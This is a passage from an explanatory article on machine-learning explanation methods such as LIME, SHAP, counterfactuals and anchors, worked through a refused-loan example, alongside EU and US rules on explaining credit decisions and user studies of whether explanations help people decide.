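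*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Developers could choose how much agreement to aim for. This would spare them some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### Foundations before new methods

Four years later, many practitioners still did not know how to judge an explanation. *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Eighteen respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because it had rigorous research behind it. Eight had assumed the explanations were faithful or had not checked,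 and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

The same respondents were mostly satisfied. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among users who misunderstood the tools. The survey is not fully independent of the disagreement study, because Himabindu Lakkaraju co-wrote both.

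They then used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The language model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers checked, so these percentages are approximate, but the gap between new methods and definitions is much too large to be explained by classification errors.

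Moshkovitz and colleagues do not call for a halt to new explanation methods, but they want researchers to state an explanation's purpose and how to test it before inventing more. Deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of why it worked, but they argue that it had a clear measure of progress because a better network made fewer mistakes on a benchmark. Explanation methods have no such measure, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that one is possible only after researchers choose a specific question.

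## Counterfactuals, rules and the reasons the law requires

For a refused loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation identifies a change to her file that would have reversed the lender's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

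Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help an affected person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argued that a person can do all of this without knowing how the model works. Martens and Provost's explanations list words to remove, while a counterfactual can also include something that is missing, such as a long credit history.

The method runs the model itself on the changed file, rather than fitting a surrogate as LIME does. A statement like "without the debt, your score would have been 0.6" is therefore exactly right for that model.

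### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turn training around: they keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a target. The program looks for the changed file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between the two files. The number λ sets how much a missed target counts compared with the size of the change. The program raises λ until the model's output is close enough to the target.

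Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |change in feature k| ÷ MAD of feature k

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance between people's values for a feature and the median. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less if people differ a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute changes, rather than squared ones, favours counterfactuals that change only a few features and are therefore easier to read.

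In the loan example, each feature is 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest. The median is 0.5 and so is the MAD, so each change adds 2 to the distance. With a target of 0.5, the refused applicant's options are:

| Change to her file | Score | Distance | Total with λ = 10 | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| No debt | 0.6 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Long history | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
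| No debt and long history | 0.9 | 4 | 5.6 | 20 |

With λ at 10, leaving her file unchanged gives the lowest total, so the program has to raise λ. At 100, it picks the long history. Clearing the debt is an equally large change, and the program picks the long history only because it gives a score of exactly 0.5, while clearing the debt overshoots that target. An applicant would have little reason to object to a score of 0.6. If the program only required a score of at least 0.5, the two changes would tie.

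The distance formula also fails for some yes-or-no features. If 70% of applicants have no debt, the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero, so such features need another scale.

### Small, plausible and possible

Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, the answer depended heavily on the distance:

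| | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Real values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The five students in the example had real averages between 2.4 and 3.7, so 8.4 is not a plausible answer. The plain squared distance produced it because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, which meant that a large change in grades added little to the distance.

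The search also produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 for one student, although the data recorded race only as 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at each value and keeping the closer result. The lender's model has the same problem if the program treats its features as continuous. The search would settle on a debt of about 0.25, although an applicant either has a debt or does not.

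A particular person may be unable to make the changes an explanation describes, even when the resulting file is plausible. With the third distance, both black students in the example received explanations that changed their race. One needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and had to be white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network treated black students worse, which could help someone contest a decision. A program that offered only changes within the student's control would hide this evidence.

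The best counterfactual therefore depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, which the program can find by starting the search from different random inputs. Two are enough for the refused loan applicant, who would have got the loan either without her debt or with a long credit history. With many features, the list could be very long, and the lender would have to choose from it. If one counterfactual changed the applicant's race, the lender would have an obvious reason to show a different one.

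The usefulness of a counterfactual also depends on how long the change takes. The applicant may be able to repay a small debt within months, but building a long credit history takes years. By then the lender may have replaced the model, and the counterfactual applies only to the model that made the decision.

### Changing the score without changing the risk

A change can reverse the lender's decision without making the applicant more likely to repay. Suppose she borrows from her brother to pay off the debt in her file. Her score rises to 0.6 and the lender approves her, but she still owes the same amount. If many applicants did this, a file without debt would become a weaker sign that someone can repay, and the lender would probably retrain its model.

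A model can make good predictions from features that do not cause the outcome. The counterfactual method of Wachter et al. does not model cause and effect. It treats features as independent, so it can change one and leave the rest as they were, even if they would change together in real life. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a higher income that would require a different career, and suggest changing both in the same counterfactual.

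They left causes out for two reasons. An accurate causal model is difficult to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. Also, a person who checks her file for mistakes does not need one. If the debt in her file belongs to someone with the same name, she can learn from the counterfactual that correcting this one entry would have got her the loan.

The second reason is convincing for errors but not for advice. In another test, Wachter and colleagues' program calculated that a network would have given one woman a diabetes risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3 two hours after a glucose test. This is true of the network, but it does not show that a treatment bringing her insulin to that level would change her risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accept that medical professionals choosing a treatment might benefit from a causal model.

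### Anchors: rules that fix a prediction

A counterfactual shows what would change a prediction. An anchor is a rule that gives conditions sufficient to keep the prediction the same. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018 because readers could misapply LIME's weights to other inputs. LIME may correctly show that "not" makes the sentence "This movie is not bad" more positive, but a reader could wrongly conclude that "not" has the same effect in "This movie is not very good". An anchor for the first sentence would be the rule that "not" and "bad" together lead to a positive prediction.

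Two numbers describe a rule:

- **Precision:** of the inputs that satisfy the rule, the share that get the same prediction as the one in question.
- **Coverage:** the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions from the input one at a time. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by running the model on altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and it samples more inputs when it is still unclear which candidates are more precise. Among the rules that very probably reach a required precision, such as 95%, it looks for the one with the highest coverage.

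For the refused loan applicant, the main candidates are:

| Rule for refusal | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 75% | 50% |
| No long history | 75% | 50% |
| Stable income and existing debt | 50% | 25% |
| **Existing debt and no long history** | **100%** | **25%** |
| All three entries in her file | 100% | 12.5% |

The program would choose the rule in bold, which means refusal whatever the applicant's income. A loan officer could apply this rule correctly to another applicant, but she could not safely do the same with a LIME chart. The rule also happens to contain both entries the refused applicant could change to get the loan.

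An anchor can correctly state what was enough for a refusal without telling the applicant what would be enough for an approval. For example, an applicant might have a debt, no income and no long history. The rule "no stable income" has 100% precision and 50% coverage, so the program would choose it over the rule about debt and history. If she then found a steady job, her score would rise to only 0.2 and the lender would refuse her again.

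If the required precision is below 100%, a rule can also omit a change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose fewer than one in 20 applicants with a debt have both an income and a long credit history. "Existing debt" would then have a precision above 95%, and the program could leave credit history out of the rule. The refused applicant would not learn that a long history would have got her the loan despite the debt.

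### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation.

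Eight years later, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

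An earlier CJEU judgment, in the SCHUFA case, brought assessments by outside agencies under these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when it accepts or rejects a customer.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides a genuine right to an explanation. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if its model is complicated. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the woman's value for each factor and a list of other scores covering about a year.

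Under the judgment, the national court could also find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result, an explanation that closely resembles a counterfactual. The press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

A LIME or SHAP chart would meet part of this standard, because it lists the data and shows which entries counted for and against the applicant. However, LIME's weights come from a surrogate model fitted after the decision, which makes it harder to argue that they describe the principles the lender applied. Both charts also understate how much clearing the debt would help the refused applicant when LIME uses its default settings and SHAP uses the average applicant as its baseline.

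Neither chart reliably shows how different data would have changed the result, so a lender that sent only a chart would take a legal risk. It could reduce that risk with a short written explanation: "We used your income, debts and length of credit history. We would have approved you without the debt or with a long history." The second sentence, the counterfactual, might not be enough alone because it doesn't mention that the lender used her income.

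Companies may worry that an explanation will reveal trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals had an advantage here because they reveal little about a model's inner workings. Under the CJEU's judgment, a company that believes the required information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow this.

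Regulators also penalise companies for telling people too little. In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, states that the fine was partly for failing to inform drivers sufficiently about automated decisions. The summary cites Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, so the finding gives little guidance on how to explain a single deactivation. Uber has appealed.

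The French data protection authority, the CNIL, notes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had already been fined €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers. According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch authority plans further guidance on the right to explanation, which may clarify what an adequate explanation contains.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The right would therefore cover a refusal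 by a loan officer who had consulted the lender's model, unless other EU law already gave the applicant the same right.

A LIME or SHAP chart could help explain the main elements of the decision, but not the system's role in it. The chart shows how the model reached a score of 0.2, but not whether the loan officer had to follow that score, checked it against other documents or ignored it. The lender would have to add this information even if the chart were perfectly accurate.

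A package of amendments in 2026, known as the Omnibus, postponed much of the Act. According to the National Law Review, the requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before then.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

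American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before LIME or SHAP existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, so a lender cannot just say that an applicant's score was too low.

The lender's duty is narrower than the one in the GDPR. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The refused applicant's notice could therefore list "existing debt" and "length of credit history" without saying that changing either one would have been enough for approval.

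A lender could use SHAP to choose these reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare an applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender's model has no separate points for debt or history, but SHAP attributions can be used instead.

With all applicants as the baseline, debt and the lack of a long history both have negative attributions, so the notice would list both. The result can change if the lender uses applicants at the pass mark as the baseline instead. The only applicant who scores exactly 0.5 has an income, a debt and a long history. The refused applicant differs from her only in credit history, which gets −0.3, while debt gets 0 and drops off the notice. If the lender also includes the applicant who scores 0.6, debt gets −0.2 and is listed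 again.

LIME's chart would also give both reasons if it showed all three features, but a limit of two would drop her credit history. The commentary requires a lender to give every principal reason, so a setting meant to make the chart easier to read could cause the lender to break the rules.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer credit, told lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders who use them must be able to check their accuracy. The regulator can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

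## Who uses these explanations, and whether they help

The law can require a lender to give a rejected applicant an explanation, but only tests with people can show whether it helps the applicant. LIME's developers ran three such tests in 2016, and in all three the participants did work that a developer would normally do.

### LIME's tests with people

In the first test, Ribeiro and colleagues asked paid online crowd workers which of two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each compared the two classifiers' explanations for six messages, with at most six words per explanation. The correct choice was the classifier trained on cleaned messages, although it had lower accuracy on held-out messages.

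Four groups of 100 workers tried to identify the better classifier. Two groups saw LIME's explanations, and the other two saw lists of words that a program had found by removing one word after another. Within each pair, one group got randomly chosen messages and the other got messages chosen by submodular pick. All four groups did well, and the group with LIME and submodular pick did best.

Every group saw explanations with the messages, so the test compared explanation methods and did not measure what the workers would have noticed without them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study as evidence that the workers would have noticed little. Participants in that study looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still missed the serious problems in the data.

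In the second test, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read explanations of ten messages and marked the words that the classifier should not use. For each person, Ribeiro and colleagues removed the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. They then showed each of these ten classifiers to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

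The repaired classifiers did better on the web pages about religion, which the workers never saw. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three people in succession could repair a classifier in just under 11 minutes. When submodular pick chose the messages, workers removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which at least half of the workers had marked. When the messages were chosen randomly, workers removed 157 words and improved the classifier less.

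For the third test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

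| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Lower trust was the right result here because the classifier was not trustworthy. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME's help, but that is unlikely to account for the whole rise from 12 to 25. A control group that saw the plain photographs twice would have shown how many did.

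Choosing between models, deleting features and finding a false cue are all steps in building a model, even when laypeople do them. No participant in these tests had to decide an individual case, as a loan officer does, or received a decision about themselves.

### Engineers as the main readers

In 2020, most people who read explanations of single predictions at work were still engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods and described what they would want from them. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described how they used such explanations.

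The most common explanations gave each feature a score, most often calculated with Shapley values. Machine-learning engineers and researchers were the most frequent readers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. In a selection of eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues describe, engineers read the explanations in five, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators read them in three. The people affected by the decisions did not read them in any of the eight.

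None of the interviewees had deployed a global explanation method. Local explanations had therefore spread through these organisations without reaching the people they seem designed for.

One organisation in the study explained credit models for banks. Before deployment, risk analysts looked at a model's Shapley values to check that it relied on the features a person would use. Loan officers could also see the values, and the banks' customer support staff could use them to tell applicants what had gone into a decision, but applicants did not see the explanations. The organisation had also tried LIME and found that its explanations often did not match human intuition.

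Another organisation detected drivers' facial expressions in video. Its engineers used heatmaps to check a program that recognised raised cheeks, and found that it relied mainly on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. They could examine the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames, and averaging pixels across different pictures produces nothing meaningful.

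The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation:

- **Explanations often looked wrong to experts.** Some models had learned accidental patterns, which an engineer could investigate but a customer would find baffling. Some organisations had an expert check each explanation before anyone else saw it.
- **Some methods were too slow.** An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long. When the insurer did run it, the program often named the same few unusual drivers for everyone.
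- **Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find.** Many programs returned a rough approximation, or simply the most similar person in the training data who had received the opposite decision.
- **Explanations could leak information.** An outsider who collected enough of them might learn about the model or about the people in its training data.
- **Nobody had decided what the explanation was for.** One research scientist said that managers had strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it had become a box to tick.

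The last reason is the easiest to fix, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend starting with it. An organisation should first identify the readers, ask them what they need to know, and then choose a method.

The sample was not representative. Researchers from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, led the study, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the non-profit. It had a stated interest in openness towards the public, so its members were probably more willing than other organisations to show explanations to outsiders. Partnership on AI concluded in *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals* that the methods had to improve before the public could use them to evaluate automated decisions.

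The interviews also took place before the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, so more applicants may receive one now. Later studies of explanation tools at work have mostly recruited data scientists. That fits what Bhatt and colleagues found, but a study that recruits only data scientists cannot show how many applicants receive explanations.

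### What data scientists read into the charts

If engineers are the main readers, explanations must at least work for them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they often had in their work. The researchers then built those problems into a dataset and watched 11 data scientists look for them.

The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP charts, and the other six used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so can be read directly. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

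| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would still work today | 10 of 11 |
| Improving a model from a few cases | Explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | An age of 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same feature twice | Education recorded in two forms | 3 of 11 |
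| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly working hours in four uneven groups | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate values | 1 of 11 |

The question about outdated data almost revealed the problem, and no participant needed a chart to answer it. The last four problems were hidden in the data. For example, the false ages produced a spike in the model's predictions at age 38, but seven of the 11 participants did not identify the cause.

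Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many tended to favour putting the model into use even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated charts that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often. Some participants trusted the charts because the tools were publicly available, or simply because there was a chart.

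Even if a SHAP chart is exact, a developer can misread it and approve a faulty model. This failure is different from those caused by sampling or a badly chosen baseline.

Experience changes how people use the charts, but it does not guarantee that they read them better. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic passenger data with SHAP. The novices based their exploration on the charts, which made them open to new ideas but also likely to rely too much on SHAP. The experts started with their own hypotheses and looked only at charts relevant to them.

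In a ten-question quiz at the end, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and such widely varying scores, the difference could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to the novices reading the charts more thoroughly than the experts, who skimmed them. Both groups were about equally confident, at around 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers also had to discard their first round of recruitment. Hundreds of volunteers had scored well on a test of AI knowledge, but the interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Researchers who test understanding online now have to make sure that participants' answers are their own.

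### Understanding, trust and accuracy

An explanation should make sense to a decision-maker and also improve their decisions. A loan officer may understand why the model gave a score of 0.2 and still make a worse decision than they would have without the explanation. Researchers therefore separately measure whether people understand the model, how much they trust it, and how often they decide correctly with its help.

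Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate house prices with the help of a regression model. As Kaur and colleagues summarise the results, participants found it easier to predict the output of a model with few features, but were no more willing to follow it. Seeing the model's workings could also give them too much to take in and lead them to follow the model even when it was wrong.

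Many earlier experiments had found that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed such experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the model alone did better than the person and the model together. In one house price experiment, for example, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone. If the model is that much better, anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their results, whether or not it helps them judge its advice.

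Bansal and colleagues, who included LIME's lead developer Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. They tested 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 per group. Some decided whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from a law school entrance exam.

For the reviews, the model was right 84% of the time. Some groups saw only its suggested answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw highlights on the words that LIME had identified as the reasons for the answer. Participants earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by accepting every suggestion.

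On the beer reviews, the results were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| The model alone | 84% |
| People who saw the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME's highlights | 88% |

The model's advice helped the teams do better than either partner alone, but the highlights added no measurable benefit. The difference between 89% and 88% could be chance, and the highlights did not significantly improve results on the book reviews or exam questions either.

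On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explanations of the suggested answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average obscured both effects. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice but didn't help them judge whether it was correct.

The same thing could happen to a loan officer. Suppose the lender's model gives correct advice on 80 of 100 applications and wrong advice on 20:

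| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that she follows | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice that she rejects | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Her accuracy is the same, but she now catches six of the model's mistakes instead of ten, which matters if her job is to protect applicants from them.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by also highlighting evidence for the other answer. One version did this only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed less often with the model's uncertain advice, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlighting phrases chosen by a person instead of by LIME did not help significantly either, so LIME was not the only cause of the problem.

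Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence rated its help as useful. Among those who saw phrases chosen by a person, with phrases for both sides when the model was uncertain, 70% did. The gap was similar on the other two tasks. In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians ranked explanations as the most important requirement for a computer adviser. Both results show that people want explanations, which is a reason to provide them, but not that explanations improve people's decisions.

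### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses every result as a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary, to make experiments with different tasks comparable.

On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on these questions and more on how to divide a task between people and AI.

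Explanations may still have an effect, even though the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference. It compared experiments with and without explanations, which also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Explanations might help with some types of AI and harm with others, but the analysis included too few studies to test this. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues are stronger evidence about the effect of explanations, because their groups did the same task with the same model and differed only in what the display showed. These experiments also found no general benefit.

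The same team's newer analysis did find a benefit linked to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people who work with generative AI, such as chatbots, and combine their results. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI help did better on average than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI provided an explanation. If explanations made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 analyses.

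There are three reasons not to treat this as a reversal. The analysis tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for their number, which makes chance findings more likely. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as using a stronger AI, and the gain over people alone was larger when the AI was stronger. Most importantly for LIME and SHAP, the analysis excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so it would have left out one about the lender's formula. A chatbot's reasons for its own answer are also a different kind of explanation from a chart of a credit model.

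*AutoAnalysis* also depends on AI agents having read the papers correctly. When a second AI system checked their work, it agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about full papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Evidence on whether LIME, SHAP and similar methods help users is growing slowly, because only about one in nine of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified included a user study.

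### Trust in a court ruling

Some studies measure only trust, and in those, explanations do well. According to a 2026 press release, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All the answers were on a seven-point scale:

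| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release presents the increase in trust as a benefit for courts. For the person who lost the case, the explanation may have saved her the cost of a hopeless appeal if the ruling was right, but it made her less likely to appeal if the ruling was wrong.

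The figures measure how much people trusted a decision, not whether they could tell a sound decision from a faulty one. People who could tell the difference would trust some decisions more after reading the explanation and others less. In the wolf and husky test, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three after they saw the explanations. This was a success because the classifier was bad, but it would count as a failure if success were measured by increased trust.

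In the researchers' analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which suggests that the content of the explanation was not the main cause. People have good reason to care about respect, and a court treats them better when it explains itself. But a polite explanation with low fidelity might make a reader feel just as respected. The refused loan applicant could receive a clear, courteous chart that understates how much her debt mattered. She might then feel fairly treated and never ask the question that would have got her the loan.

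Someone who has lost money or custody of a child in a real ruling may also read the explanation more critically than someone who only imagines the ruling, or take it to a lawyer who does.

### When explanations do help

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that "Do explanations help?" is too broad a question. The results depend on the task, the display and what the reader already knows.

LIME worked well on tasks where readers knew something relevant that the model had not learned. The students knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf, and the crowd workers knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. In the beer experiment, participants could read the whole review, so highlighting a few of its words gave them little new information.

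Bansal and colleagues' results for book reviews fit this argument. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the model got wrong. On those reviews, people who saw the model's reasons were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. This may be because obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the model less.

It also matters whether the person or the model is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments with the same design, and in two of them the model was right 73% of the time. People asked to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which was worse than the model alone. People asked to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule advice. An explanation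 may be of little help to a loan officer who predicts repayment less accurately than the model does.

How an explanation is presented seems to affect whether it helps. Submodular pick improved people's choices in LIME's own tests by changing only which messages they saw. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists did better with one of the two tools than with the other. Naqvi and colleagues cite research in which well-designed explanations reduced over-reliance by making the model's advice easier to check. A loan officer can easily check "existing debt" against a bank statement, but checking a coloured region on an X-ray may take as much skill as making the diagnosis.

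**The reader's knowledge.** In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten machine-learning practitioners could answer questions with a new explanation tool, though they struggled with some of the ideas behind it. One was the prior probability of a class, which for the lender is the share of all applications that are approved. The paper recommends including a good tutorial with such tools, even for experienced users. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence that people who can correctly predict a model's behavior work better with it and are better at finding its faults.

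This reply convincingly explains why the results vary, but it also limits what anyone can claim for a method in general. If LIME helps only with the right task, display and training, a hospital or bank cannot rely on tests that used beer reviews or pictures of wolves, and would have to test the explanations with its own staff. The reply could also become an excuse, since a method's defenders can always blame the display when a trial finds no benefit. Bansal and colleagues tried several displays, and none significantly improved on a simple percentage.

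The conditions are easier to meet for developers than for anyone else. A developer can take a tutorial, try another chart and run the model again, while an applicant has only one letter to read. No participant in the trials described here had received a real decision about their own life. They worked as developers, made decisions with a model's help, or imagined a ruling against them.

A lender could test its explanation letters by sending some refused applicants a SHAP chart and others a counterfactual, then asking each of them what would have changed the decision. It could check their answers by running the model on files with those changes. The lender could also count how many people in each group found a mistake in their file, and how many later got a loan and repaid it.

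## Explanations in ordinary language

An applicant who can't read a SHAP chart could instead get a paragraph of plain English written by a large language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The lender can calculate SHAP values for its credit model and have a language model put them into words. Or it can have a language model assess the application and then have the same model explain its assessment. The applicant may not notice the difference, but only the first method provides numbers that someone can compare with the text.

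### Putting SHAP values into words

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a typical procedure to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education:

1. Calculate the SHAP values for one person's prediction.
2. Rank the features by the size of their values, ignoring the signs, and keep the top three.
3. Write a prompt with these three values, a description of what SHAP values mean, the person's data, the averages among accepted people, the predicted probability and the decision threshold.
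4. Have a language model write an explanation of up to 250 words.
5. Use another language model to extract the facts stated in the text, and compare them with the original numbers.

The last step checks whether the text correctly states each feature's value, the direction of each effect, and the order of the features.

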